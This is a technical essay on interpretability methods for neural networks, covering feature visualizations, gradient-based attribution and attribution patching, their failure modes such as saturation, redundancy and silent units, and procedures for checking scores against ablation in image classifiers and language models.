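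In their main experiments, the researchers selected sparse-autoencoder features that gradient times input ranked among the three most important for a prediction. Participants saw a synthetic visualization of each feature, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature fired. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph or described the feature in words, instead of choosing between two answers. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. On a scale where chance is 50, the clicks scored 86 for a model trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a model of similar size trained without labels. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, so asking users whether they understand an icon is a poor way to test it.

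### Icons that deceive

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations display almost anything. In one example, they combined a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts into a new unit, using a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualization. The new unit copies the feather unit when the network receives a photograph and the donut unit during visualization, so its icon is a donut even though it responds to feathers in photographs.

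Applying this trick to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant made the units' icons show the Mona Lisa. A second method, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer nearly identical icons without changing the network's accuracy. An auditor therefore can't rely on such icons when the network comes from someone with a motive to hide its behaviour.

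Another of their experiments matters more in practice because it used an ordinary InceptionV1, and most builders work with networks that nobody has tampered with. They compared the activity caused by the synthetic image for a class with the activity caused by photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic image resembled photographs of its own class about as little as photographs of other classes. The similarity increased only in the last third. This suggests that the network processes the synthetic images very differently from photographs. But the experiment used visualizations of whole classes, so it is weaker evidence about icons for hidden channels.

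Two units can also have the same icon but behave completely differently. For example, both might reach their maximum activation of 1 on the same image, while the first is close to 0 on nearly every other image and the second is close to 1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, knowing the images with the highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee a useful prediction about any other image. They recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside example photographs and other methods.

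### Units with several meanings

A picture that accurately shows what activates a unit most may not show what activates it in a particular photograph. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found a channel in ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow and skiing but also, at lower activations, to dog-like animals. If this channel supports "Labrador retriever" in a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a display that illustrates units by their strongest activations would put a picture of snow next to a correct positive score.

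They also removed each of ResNet-50's channels in turn and measured how much this changed the network's predictions on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that most strongly activated a channel accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth for 31%. Strong activations matter more than average, but most of a channel's effect occurs on images that its icon may not resemble.

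Olah and colleagues called units that respond to a mixture of ideas "poly-semantic" and suggested two remedies. A display could show several visualizations of each unit, made to differ so that they reveal its different meanings, or it could replace the units with directions that each have a clearer meaning. They also argued that an imperfect detector can still be useful, and that seeing its mistakes can be informative.

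Experiments in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) support using NMF directions rather than single channels, based on tests with ResNet50 and VGG16. The 481 participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate a channel or direction and nine contrasting ones, then chose which of two further photographs matched the first set. They did better with the directions, especially in deeper layers. The experiments controlled for a flaw in earlier tests that had let people use the general subject of the photographs as a clue. Because the references were photographs, the study doesn't show that synthetic icons of the directions are accurate.

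### Summit and whole classes

The 2018 displays all explain one photograph at a time. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is an interactive system that uses the 1.2 million images of ImageNet to summarise how InceptionV1 responds to all the photographs of a class.

For each photograph, the system records every channel's highest activation at any position. It then keeps the most active channels in each layer until they make up 3% of the layer's total. A channel's importance for a class is the number of the class's photographs in which it is kept. To measure a connection, the system applies the weights that link an earlier channel to a later one and records the largest resulting value anywhere in the image. It counts how often each earlier channel is among the later channel's five strongest influences. Finally, PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the points of a network by their connections,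 selects the channels to show.

The result is a diagram of icons joined by lines. Hovering over an icon brings up several alternative visualizations and ten image patches that strongly activate the channel. Hohman and colleagues call the diagram an attribution graph, but unlike the attribution scores described so far, its importance counts and line widths are not based on the gradient of a class logit. They show what the network usually detects in photographs of a class, which may differ from what makes it choose that class.

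The diagram for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, contains many detectors for fingers, hands and people. The researchers found that most of the training photographs of tench showed a person holding the fish. The diagram for lionfish, which have venomous spines and which people rarely hold, contains no such detectors. These findings make it plausible that the network uses hands to recognise tench. To establish this, one would have to remove the hand detectors and check whether the tench logit falls.

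Because the system ranked channels by activation, five very active ones, including one that responds to the frame of the image, appeared important for many unrelated classes. Hohman and colleagues excluded them and regenerated all the diagrams. Scoring channels by their effect on a class logit might have lowered the rank of these five automatically, but only if their activity had little effect on that logit.

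## What a linear estimate misses

The five small functions in the table show most of what can go wrong with activation times gradient. Each h is a unit's activation, and y is the target.

| Problem | Function | Activations | Scores | Fall in y when one unit goes to zero | Fall when all units go to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature | y = h² | 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
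| Joint causes | y = h₁ × h₂ | 2 and 3 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| Redundancy | y = min(1, h₁ + h₂) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Silent unit | y = 2h₁ − 3h₂ | 2 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 4 |

With saturation and curvature, the linear score differs from the result of ablation, so a better approximation would help. For the other three functions, the scores match single-unit ablation exactly but leave out something important about how the output was produced. A more accurate estimate of ablation can't fix that, because the problem is describing each unit with one number.

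### Saturation

The first function comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which applies it to a network's input. It could also arise inside an image classifier. Suppose h is an ear detector with an activation of 2. A unit in the next layer, ReLU(1 − h), is active only when there is no ear, and it lowers the logit for "dog". When an ear is in view, this unit is inactive and a slight change in h doesn't activate it, so the gradient and the score are both 0. But removing the ear detector activates the unit, and the logit falls from 1 to 0.

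Stronger evidence can get a lower score. If the ear is half hidden and h is 0.5, then y is 0.5, the gradient is 1 and the score is 0.5, which is correct. Uncovering the ear raises the logit but reduces the score to zero.

A user might notice saturation when the network is confident but the heatmap is nearly blank. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) shows this by varying a parameter that controls saturation in networks that classify strings of letters. As saturation increased, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%, while the share of completely blank gradient-times-input heatmaps rose from 0.2% to 99.8%.

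In language models, saturation is a particular problem for attention heads. A head gives each earlier word a score, and softmax turns these scores into weights that set how much information the head takes from each word. When one word has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores hardly affect the weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α).

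If an attention head is choosing between two words and gives one a weight of 0.001, raising that word's attention score by 6.9 raises its weight to 0.5. The gradient at the starting point is about 0.001, so the linear estimate predicts a rise of only 0.007, about seventy times too small. *AtP* found signs of this in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Many of the components that the linear estimate wrongly ranked as unimportant greatly changed the attention weights when replaced.

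### Curvature

For y = h² at h = 3, the gradient is 6 and the score is 18, but the true effect is only 9. The score is twice as large because the gradient averages 3 between h = 0 and h = 3. In general, the score is too high when the gradient at the actual activation is steeper than its average between zero and that activation. With saturation, the gradient is shallower at the actual activation than on average, so the score is too low.

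You can detect curvature by lowering the activation partway. Halving h lowers y from 9 to 2.25, a drop of 6.75. If the response were linear, y would drop by half the score, or 9.

A network made of ReLUs and weighted sums can't compute a square exactly, but it can come close. For example, y = h + 2 × ReLU(h − 1) + 2 × ReLU(h − 2) equals h² when h is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At h = 3, the gradient is 5, so the unit's score is 3 × 5 = 15, but removing the unit lowers y by only 9. The function bends at h = 1 and h = 2 but is straight near h = 3, so nothing near h = 3 indicates that the score is wrong.

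These bends also make scores jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. An input of 9.99 gives an output of 0 and a score of 0, while an input of 10.01 gives an output of 0.01 and a score of 10.01. Two almost identical photographs could therefore produce very different explanations, which is another sign a user could look for.

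*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that most of the error in language models comes from the layers that process a unit's activation afterwards, and that the shape of the unit's own activation function is a poor guide to it. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the final output as that neuron's input changes. The curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In one example, a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect of all the heads, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

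Even a modest error can make an important unit look negligible if its effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the target by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the estimate exaggerates the indirect effect by 10%, the total becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the correct value. *AtP* examined three neurons in Pythia-12B that the estimate had badly underrated. In two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, which suggests heavy cancellation. The median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. (The third neuron had no direct effect, so this explanation doesn't apply to it in the same way.)

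### Joint causes

Multiplication is the simplest case in which an effect depends on two units together. For y = h₁ × h₂ at activations of 2 and 3, removing either unit lowers y from 6 to 0. Each unit's score of 6 is therefore correct, but the scores add up to 12. As explained earlier, scores add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases because doubling all the activations doubles the output. Here, doubling them quadruples the output, so the scores add up to twice the output.

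Language models often multiply activations, since an attention head multiplies its attention weights by the information it takes from each word. Image classifiers such as GoogLeNet can produce a similar effect with a bias, as in the earlier example ReLU(A + B − 1), which needs both components. When A and B are both 1, the output is 1, but the linear estimate gives each component a score of 1, for a total of 2.

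The scores omit the *interaction*, which is the effect of the two units together minus the effects of each one alone. For the product, each unit alone produces 0 and both together produce 6, so the interaction is 6. We could report this number as well, but the layer mixed4d has 103,488 units and therefore about 5.4 billion pairs, and larger groups can interact too.

We can detect a joint cause only by removing units together. If two units score 6 each but removing both lowers the target by only 6, adding their scores or drawing them as two separate bands of width 6 would overstate their combined effect.

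### Redundancy

If either of two units is enough to produce an output, removing only one doesn't change it. Shrikumar and colleagues make this point about both gradients and ablation using min(1, h₁ + h₂), the same function as 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) in the earlier example. In the saturation example, the "no ear" unit would become a "no dog parts" unit that either an ear or a snout keeps inactive, so only removing both detectors lowers the logit.

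*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates this to a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break, because the other would have broken it anyway. Mueller concludes that methods that test one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. This is a serious problem for an auditor because a network may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, in which case the missed causes would not be a random sample.

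However, it's unclear how often trained networks behave like the two rocks. Mueller notes that similar components usually add to each other's effects, so each still makes a measurable difference, and that nobody had yet demonstrated complete, simultaneous redundancy in a large language model.

There is much better evidence for backups, which take over when another component fails. When GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John", some attention heads copy the right name, and others do more of this if researchers remove the main ones. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the backups respond more as more of the main heads are removed, while randomly chosen heads hardly respond. Holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they couldn't compensate, reduced the model's margin in favour of the right name by 0.57. Such backups make the main heads look less important than they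 are, and may seem to do nothing themselves until the main heads are removed.

Besides backups, compensation can come from heads that work against the right answer. Their opposition weakens when the main heads are missing, which makes up for part of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model, not a repair that begins after the damage. Either way, the effect of removing one head includes the responses of others.

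Redundancy is hard to notice because ablating redundant units one at a time has almost no effect, which seems to confirm their near-zero scores. The best clue is that the scores account for little of a confident output, which is a reason to try removing groups of related units.

Attribution methods also differ in how they divide credit between redundant causes. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes tests on images with two patches, either of which was enough for the prediction. One method, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, usually highlighted only one patch. Most of the others highlighted both, but some of this success may be accidental, since a method that also highlights irrelevant patches would pass the same test.

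### Silent units

Any unit with an activation of zero, like the hidden snout detector, has a score of zero when the reference value is zero, and ablating it changes nothing. This happens even when the function is linear.

Suppose the last function in the table is the logit for "Irish setter", where h₁ detects a reddish coat and h₂ detects a spaniel's snout. In a photograph of a setter, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so the logit is 4. If the logit for "Sussex spaniel" is 3, the network correctly chooses the setter. If h₂ had been 1, the setter logit would have been 1 and the network would have chosen the spaniel. The correct choice therefore depended on the absence of a spaniel's snout, but the coat detector receives all of the attribution.

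In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained classifiers use absences like this. For each channel in a network's final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a small image patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the channel's activation again.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch that activates the channel least |
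|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Vision transformer | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, the patches chosen to suppress the channel greatly reduced its activation. Random patches had little effect, so the disruption caused by pasting something into a photograph can't explain the reduction. The chosen patches had a much smaller effect in the vision transformer.

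Hesse and colleagues also looked at channels that mattered for particular classes in ResNet-50. Those that responded to features of one class often responded negatively to features of a similar class. For example, features of a Leonberger suppressed one channel that supported "Border collie". They present this as a qualitative observation, but it is plausible, since ruling out similar breeds would help a network tell dogs apart. The icons in the 2018 displays would miss this suppression, because an icon made by maximising the channel's activation would show a collie and omit the Leonberger.

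Missing such evidence can have practical consequences. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones, using images in which every benign lesion appeared beside a colourful patch. They tried to stop one network from using the patch by penalising any attribution to it for the "benign" logit. When they tested this network on images with the patch beside malignant lesions instead, it recognised only 17% of those lesions as malignant. The network had apparently learned to treat the *absence* of a patch as a sign of malignancy, which the penalty didn't cover. Also penalising attribution to the patch for the "malignant" logit raised the proportion recognised to 43%. These were attributions to pixels, but the same argument applies to hidden units.

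The added penalty worked because it used one class's logit on images of another class. Similarly, in a photograph of a spaniel where h₂ is 1, the snout detector scores −3 on the setter logit, which shows its influence. Using the average activation as the reference value can also reveal this influence in the original photograph, as it did for the hidden snout earlier. Without such a comparison, a list of scores would not show the user that evidence is missing.

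### The order in which units switch on

We can also try to divide up the output by starting with every unit at zero, switching them on one by one, and crediting each with the change it causes. The credit then depends on the order in which we switch them on, a problem called *path dependence*.

For the product h₁ × h₂, switching on h₁ first has no effect because h₂ is still zero, so h₂ gets credit for the full 6 when it is switched on second. Reversing the order gives that credit to h₁. With redundant units, the first one switched on gets all the credit.

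Removing one unit while leaving the others on reverses the effect of switching that unit on last, so single-unit ablation credits every unit as if it came last. For the product, where each unit needs the other to be on, these credits add up to more than the units' combined effect. For redundant units they add up to less, because the first unit switched on already produces the effect. Activation times gradient is a linear estimate of the same last step.

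Another option is to raise all the activations together in a straight line, as integrated gradients does. The table shows the credit h₁ receives in each case. It also includes min(h₁, h₂) at activations of 1 and 3, which both sources of the earlier ReLU examples discuss.

| Function | h₁ first | h₁ last | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ × h₂ at 2 and 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| min(1, h₁ + h₂) at 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
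| min(h₁, h₂) at 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2h₁ − 3h₂ at 2 and 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the third row, h₁ is always the smaller of the two as they rise together, so it determines the output and gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders would give each unit half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues object to giving the smaller unit all the credit, because the minimum depends on both.

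Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with identical roles and values. But averaging over all possible orders also treats such inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each existing proof in favour of the straight line fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. These proofs are good reasons to use integrated gradients if you want a consistent convention, but they can't establish that h₁ really contributed 1 and h₂ contributed nothing.

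The difference between a unit's effect when it comes first and when it comes last shows how much the convention matters. For two units, this difference equals the size of their interaction, which is 6 for the product, 1 for the redundant pair and 0 for the linear function. A linear function has no path dependence, although it can still have silent units.

### The case for scores between high-level features

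In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that recent research had found many attribution methods unreliable, and that the whole idea of attribution might be flawed because of nonlinear interactions. They suggested that interfaces could show users how path-dependent a score is, but they didn't think path dependence was the main influence on their own scores.

One argument for the linear estimate is that adjacent layers are joined by a simple, "essentially linear" mapping. This argument is very strong if only a single weighted sum and a ReLU separate the layers. Suppose a unit in the next layer has an activation of 6. It receives 0.5 from each of twenty units, and other units subtract a total of 4. Removing any one of the twenty lowers the target by exactly 0.5, as its score predicts. When the target is active, an input's score is wrong only if the input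 contributes more than the target's entire activation. Removing that input leaves the target at zero, so the score is too high, as in the earlier three-unit example. This should be uncommon when hundreds of inputs each contribute a little, and it can't happen if we use the weighted sum before the ReLU as the target.

(Olah and colleagues mention possible technicalities about correlated inputs. If two detectors almost always fire together, removing only one creates a situation the network rarely encounters, even though the calculation is correct.)

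The argument quickly weakens over longer distances. One more weighted sum is enough to produce both the saturation and the redundancy examples, since both subtract the output of a ReLU from a constant. Even neighbouring layers in the 2018 displays are often this far apart, because they are the outputs of GoogLeNet's modules. Some routes through a module pass through two convolutions, each followed by a ReLU, and another includes max pooling. Three more modules lie between mixed4d and the logits, so a signal can pass through six ReLUs as well as the max pooling. The logits are an exactly linear function of the activations only at mixed5b, the last module.

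Their other reason, which covers these longer distances, is that in their experience attribution between high-level features and the output was much more consistent than attribution to the input. This is plausible, because a signal from a late layer passes through fewer nonlinear steps than a signal from a pixel. Later research on language models offers some indirect support. *AtP* measures neurons after their activation function, because the output responds more linearly to them there, and predicts that the estimate will work better for small components than for whole layers. Zhang and Wang found that correcting for curvature reduced the error by only 2–7% for neurons measured after the activation function, compared with 56–67% before it. They attribute the small reduction to a nearly linear response, but the errors could also have had a different source.

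Consistent scores can still be wrong. The saturated ear detector, for example, would wrongly score zero in every photograph with a clearly visible ear. Consistency also wouldn't rule out redundancy or silent units, since neither depends on an error in the approximation. I therefore find the defence convincing for mixed5b and for a single step between layers, and a reasonable hypothesis for mixed4d. Olah and colleagues offered no measurements to test it.

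## Checking the scores against interventions

Anyone who can run a network can test its attribution scores. A score predicts how far the target will fall if a unit moves to its reference value, so you can set a sample of units to their reference values one at a time, rerun the network after each change, and compare the actual fall with the score. Testing 84 of the 103,488 units in mixed4d takes 84 extra runs, which is manageable for almost any model.

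### A procedure for your own model

1. Match the intervention to the score. If the reference value is zero, set the unit to zero. If it comes from a second input, copy the activation from that input, in the direction the score assumes. Keep the same target.
2. Sort the units by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Divide the list into eight equal groups and pick eight units at random from each. Add the 20 highest-scoring units as a separate sample.
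3. Change each chosen unit on its own, rerun the network and record how far the target falls.
4. Compare the scores with the measured falls in size, sign and rank.
5. Search separately for important units with low scores.
6. Repeat on 10 to 15 inputs, which is roughly where Zhang and Wang found that their averages settled.

When the reference value is zero, any unit whose activation is already zero has a score and an ablation effect of exactly zero. Including thousands of these units would make the agreement look better than it is, so the sample should be drawn only from units with nonzero activations.

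The eight groups come from Zhang and colleagues, who used them to sample language-model components in their 2026 work on correcting attribution patching. When they instead estimated the typical error from the highest-scoring components alone and adjusted the other scores by it, those scores became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and task. In one case the total error nearly doubled. On one of the models, a plain random sample worked about as well as the eight groups, so the sample mainly needs to include components from below the top of the list.

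Five invented units show what such a test can miss.

| Unit | Score | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 5 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Both run from −1 to 1. If you test only the four highest-scoring units, both correlations are 1, although every score is twice the true effect. If you include E, both drop to 0. A plot of scores against measured falls and the typical error are therefore worth reporting alongside a correlation. To check the signs, you can count how often the score and the measured effect agree, leaving out units whose measured effect is negligible.

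E is a *false negative*, a unit that matters but has a low score. If such units are rare, a small random sample will probably miss them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, four of GPT-2's components accounted for 80% of the total error. *AtP* describes a way to look for false negatives without testing every low-scoring unit separately. It sets aside the highest-scoring units (1,024 in one experiment) and patches many random subsets of the rest. For each unit, it compares the average effect of the subsets that include the unit with the average effect of those that don't. The other units appear about equally often on both sides, so their effects roughly cancel, and the difference estimates the unit's own effect. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on the effect of any unit the scores missed. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions between units can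 distort the estimates.

Repeating the test on several inputs shows whether the errors are specific to one input. Averaging over inputs probably won't remove them, because Zhang and colleagues found that the scores were often wrong for the same components, and in the same direction, on different prompts for the same task.

### Early tests on image classifiers

Researchers who wanted to shrink networks ran large tests of this kind before the 2018 displays existed. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) removed each of the 4,224 channels in turn from a VGG-16 network retrained to recognise 200 species of birds. They recorded how much the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) changed, then compared the size of this change with the absolute value of activation times gradient. The table gives Spearman correlations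 for this network and two versions of AlexNet.

| Network and images | Within a layer | Across layers | Across layers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The scores rank channels fairly well within a layer, but across layers they do so only after each layer's scores are divided by their overall size. This is probably partly because the formula averages the product over a channel's positions. Removing a channel removes it at every position, so the linear estimate of the effect is the sum. VGG-16's first layer has 256 times as many positions as its last convolutional layer, so averaging shrinks the scores of early channels far more than those of late ones. The low figures across layers are therefore weak evidence that summed scores can't be compared between layers.

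The score beat simpler measures in most of these tests. Average activation had a correlation of 0.56 within the layers of VGG-16 but only 0.09 in AlexNet on ImageNet, which again shows that a channel that activates strongly may not matter much. But on ImageNet, the size of a channel's weights did almost as well as the score (0.57 versus 0.58).

These tests are also relevant to the argument that attribution works better close to the output. In VGG-16, the correlation was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the thirteenth and last convolutional layer, so accuracy didn't simply improve with depth. But these correlations are for whole channels, combined over many photographs and ignoring sign, so we can't use them to judge whether a display for one photograph has the right units with the right signs.

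A later pruning study, *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024), found no significant correlation between the scores of the removed parts and the network's final test accuracy (0.046, p = 0.39). This doesn't contradict the results above, because final accuracy depends on how well the network recovers when retrained after pruning, which the score isn't designed to predict. The finding matters for choosing what to prune, but it is weak evidence about whether the score explains the original network.

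### Components of GPT-2 and connections between them

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on GPT-2 small, using the prompts about John and Mary. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads, for the numbers inside the heads and for the outputs of most layers. They were bad for two kinds of component:

- The *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Replacing all of it at one position is a large change. The model also rescales the stream according to its overall size before each layer reads it, and a linear estimate handles this badly when the whole stream changes.
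- The first layer of neurons, known as MLP0. In GPT-2 small it seems to act as an extension of the numbers that represent each word. There are only about 50,000 possible words, so Nanda doubts that a smooth path between two of them means much to the model.

When scores are used to choose what to test, Nanda considers a false negative worse than a false positive, because later experiments will expose a unit that scores too high, but nobody will test one that scores too low. Nanda also sees an advantage in one kind of error. Some backup heads respond strongly partway through a swap of activations, but their responses cancel by the end, so activation patching shows almost no effect. The linear estimate is still likely to flag these heads for further study.

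In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored the connections between components instead of the components themselves. They wanted to recover *circuits*, the parts of a model responsible for a particular task. The existing automated method, ACDC, patches connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference. Syed and colleagues instead used attribution patching, a linear estimate, to score every connection at once, and kept those with the largest scores. They tested both methods on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out, mostly by hand. Attribution patching separated the circuit's connections from the others better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third when it used KL divergence as its target.

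Surprisingly, the approximation beat a method based on the exact measurement, even though it wasn't very accurate. On one task, completing the documentation of a computer program, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and Syed and colleagues conclude from this that the estimate overstates effects by about a factor of two. They confirmed this for several outlying connections by changing the activations gradually and watching the response flatten out.

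For the connections as a whole, the slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because its low value comes mainly from the weak correlation between the scores and the measured effects. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02, and the scores and the measured effects vary by almost the same amount.

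The estimate can still find circuits because it only has to rank the right connections near the top. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is also imperfect, since the people who found the circuits may have missed parts of them. They suggest using the estimate first and then running ACDC on the remaining connections, which gave better results than the estimate alone.

### Two causes of false negatives

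*AtP* compares the estimate with activation patching in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It measures how many runs a researcher needs to find the most important components when testing them in order of score. Using the linear estimate took far fewer runs than patching components in random order, and fewer than methods that patch components in groups. The estimate was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text instead of a carefully matched pair. The study evaluates how well the estimate ranks components, but not how accurately it predicts the sizes of effects or how common false positives are.

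Saturated attention and cancellation, both described earlier, caused serious false negatives. The study proposes an improved method, AtP*, with a remedy for each problem.

An attention head sets how much weight to give an earlier word by comparing a *query*, computed at the current word, with a *key*, computed at the earlier one. Many of the worst false negatives were queries and keys. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly after replacing a query or key, and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. In the earlier example, a change in a word's attention score raised its weight from 0.001 to 0.5, a rise of 0.499, but the linear estimate was only 0.007. AtP* would multiply the true rise by the gradient of the target with respect to the weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

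To deal with cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, AtP* recalculates the scores once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows back through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values. Take the neuron from earlier with a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, which the linear estimate exaggerates to −9.9. Suppose it sits in the first of 11 layers and one later layer carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives a score of 10, blocking any of the other nine later layers gives 0.1, and blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0. AtP* divides the sum by 10, one less than the number of layers, to make up for the lost own-layer score. The result is 1.09. (It is close to the true effect of 1 only by coincidence, but it is high enough to get the neuron noticed.)

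This remedy needs an extra backward pass for every layer, and it discards the sign of the effect. It also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because whether effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt. The researchers recommend it mainly for explaining a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend the attention remedy alone for attention components and the plain estimate for neurons.

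### How much the accuracy varies

The error can differ greatly between tasks even in the same model, so a low error on one task is weak evidence that the scores are accurate on another. Zhang and Wang measured the error for 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. The errors ranged from 7.4% to 68.7%. In Gemma-2-2B, the error was 7.4% for comparing numbers, 16.5% for choosing between names and 51.7% for recalling facts.

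The reported Kendall correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. A Kendall correlation is the share of component pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the estimate ordered between about 68% and 86% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) found an even sharper contrast in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways, such as replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions ("left" to "right") or deleting the instruction. They estimated how restoring the original attention output in each layer of the module that generates movements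 would change the error in the predicted movement, then checked selected layers by activation patching.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

None of the correlations for π0.5 is statistically significant. Its Pearson correlation has a p-value of 0.49, which implies only about 60 comparisons. That is enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the one in GR00T, but not a weak positive one.

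In some of the worst errors, the estimate had the wrong sign. In four layers of π0.5, it gave slightly positive effects, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching found negative effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.35, at least 38 times as large in magnitude. Leaving these cases out improved the ranking somewhat but hardly changed the Pearson correlation, so they don't explain the whole failure.

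Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the estimate gets worse further from the output because more nonlinear steps follow. This may be true of π0.5, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the early layers of GR00T also had large effects and the estimate tracked them well. It also isn't enough to say that whole-layer outputs are too large for a linear estimate, since the study used them in both models. The models differ in too many ways for the study to identify the cause. Its results are a good reason to repeat the check on every new model, even one that does a similar job.

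### The disagreement about saturated attention

Some researchers find that gradient scores nearly match the results of ablating each component, especially with integrated gradients. They regard the scores as mostly reliable and think the hard part is interpreting them. Others expect serious failures wherever attention is saturated, because the scores omit whatever made a head attend to one word over the rest. This especially worries them because attention that concentrated probably reflects something the network has learned well, which an explanation should include.

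The two sides are partly talking about different components. A head's output can have an accurate score even when its attention is saturated, because the information it passes on still affects the target in a roughly linear way. But the false negatives in Pythia show that the worry about its queries and keys is justified. In GPT-2 and GR00T, the scores agreed closely with interventions, at least on the tasks tested. The plain estimate is a reasonable start for finding out which heads matter, but to explain why a head attended to a particular word, it is better to recompute the attention weights, which takes very little compute.

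### When ablation is a poor yardstick

A score can be right even when an ablation disagrees with it, because ablation can push a network into a state it never reaches on real inputs. Suppose a unit's activation h always lies between 8 and 10 on real inputs, and the target is 10 × ReLU(5 − h). The target and the unit's score are then both 0 on every real input. Setting h to zero raises the target to 50, which makes the unit look extremely important, while replacing h with its average, 9, leaves the target at 0.

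Nanda gives the extreme case of zeroing a model's input words, which destroys its performance without teaching us much. *AtP*'s main definition uses only activations from a second prompt as replacements, rather than zeros or averages. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an activation that is normal on the second prompt may never occur alongside the other activations from the first.

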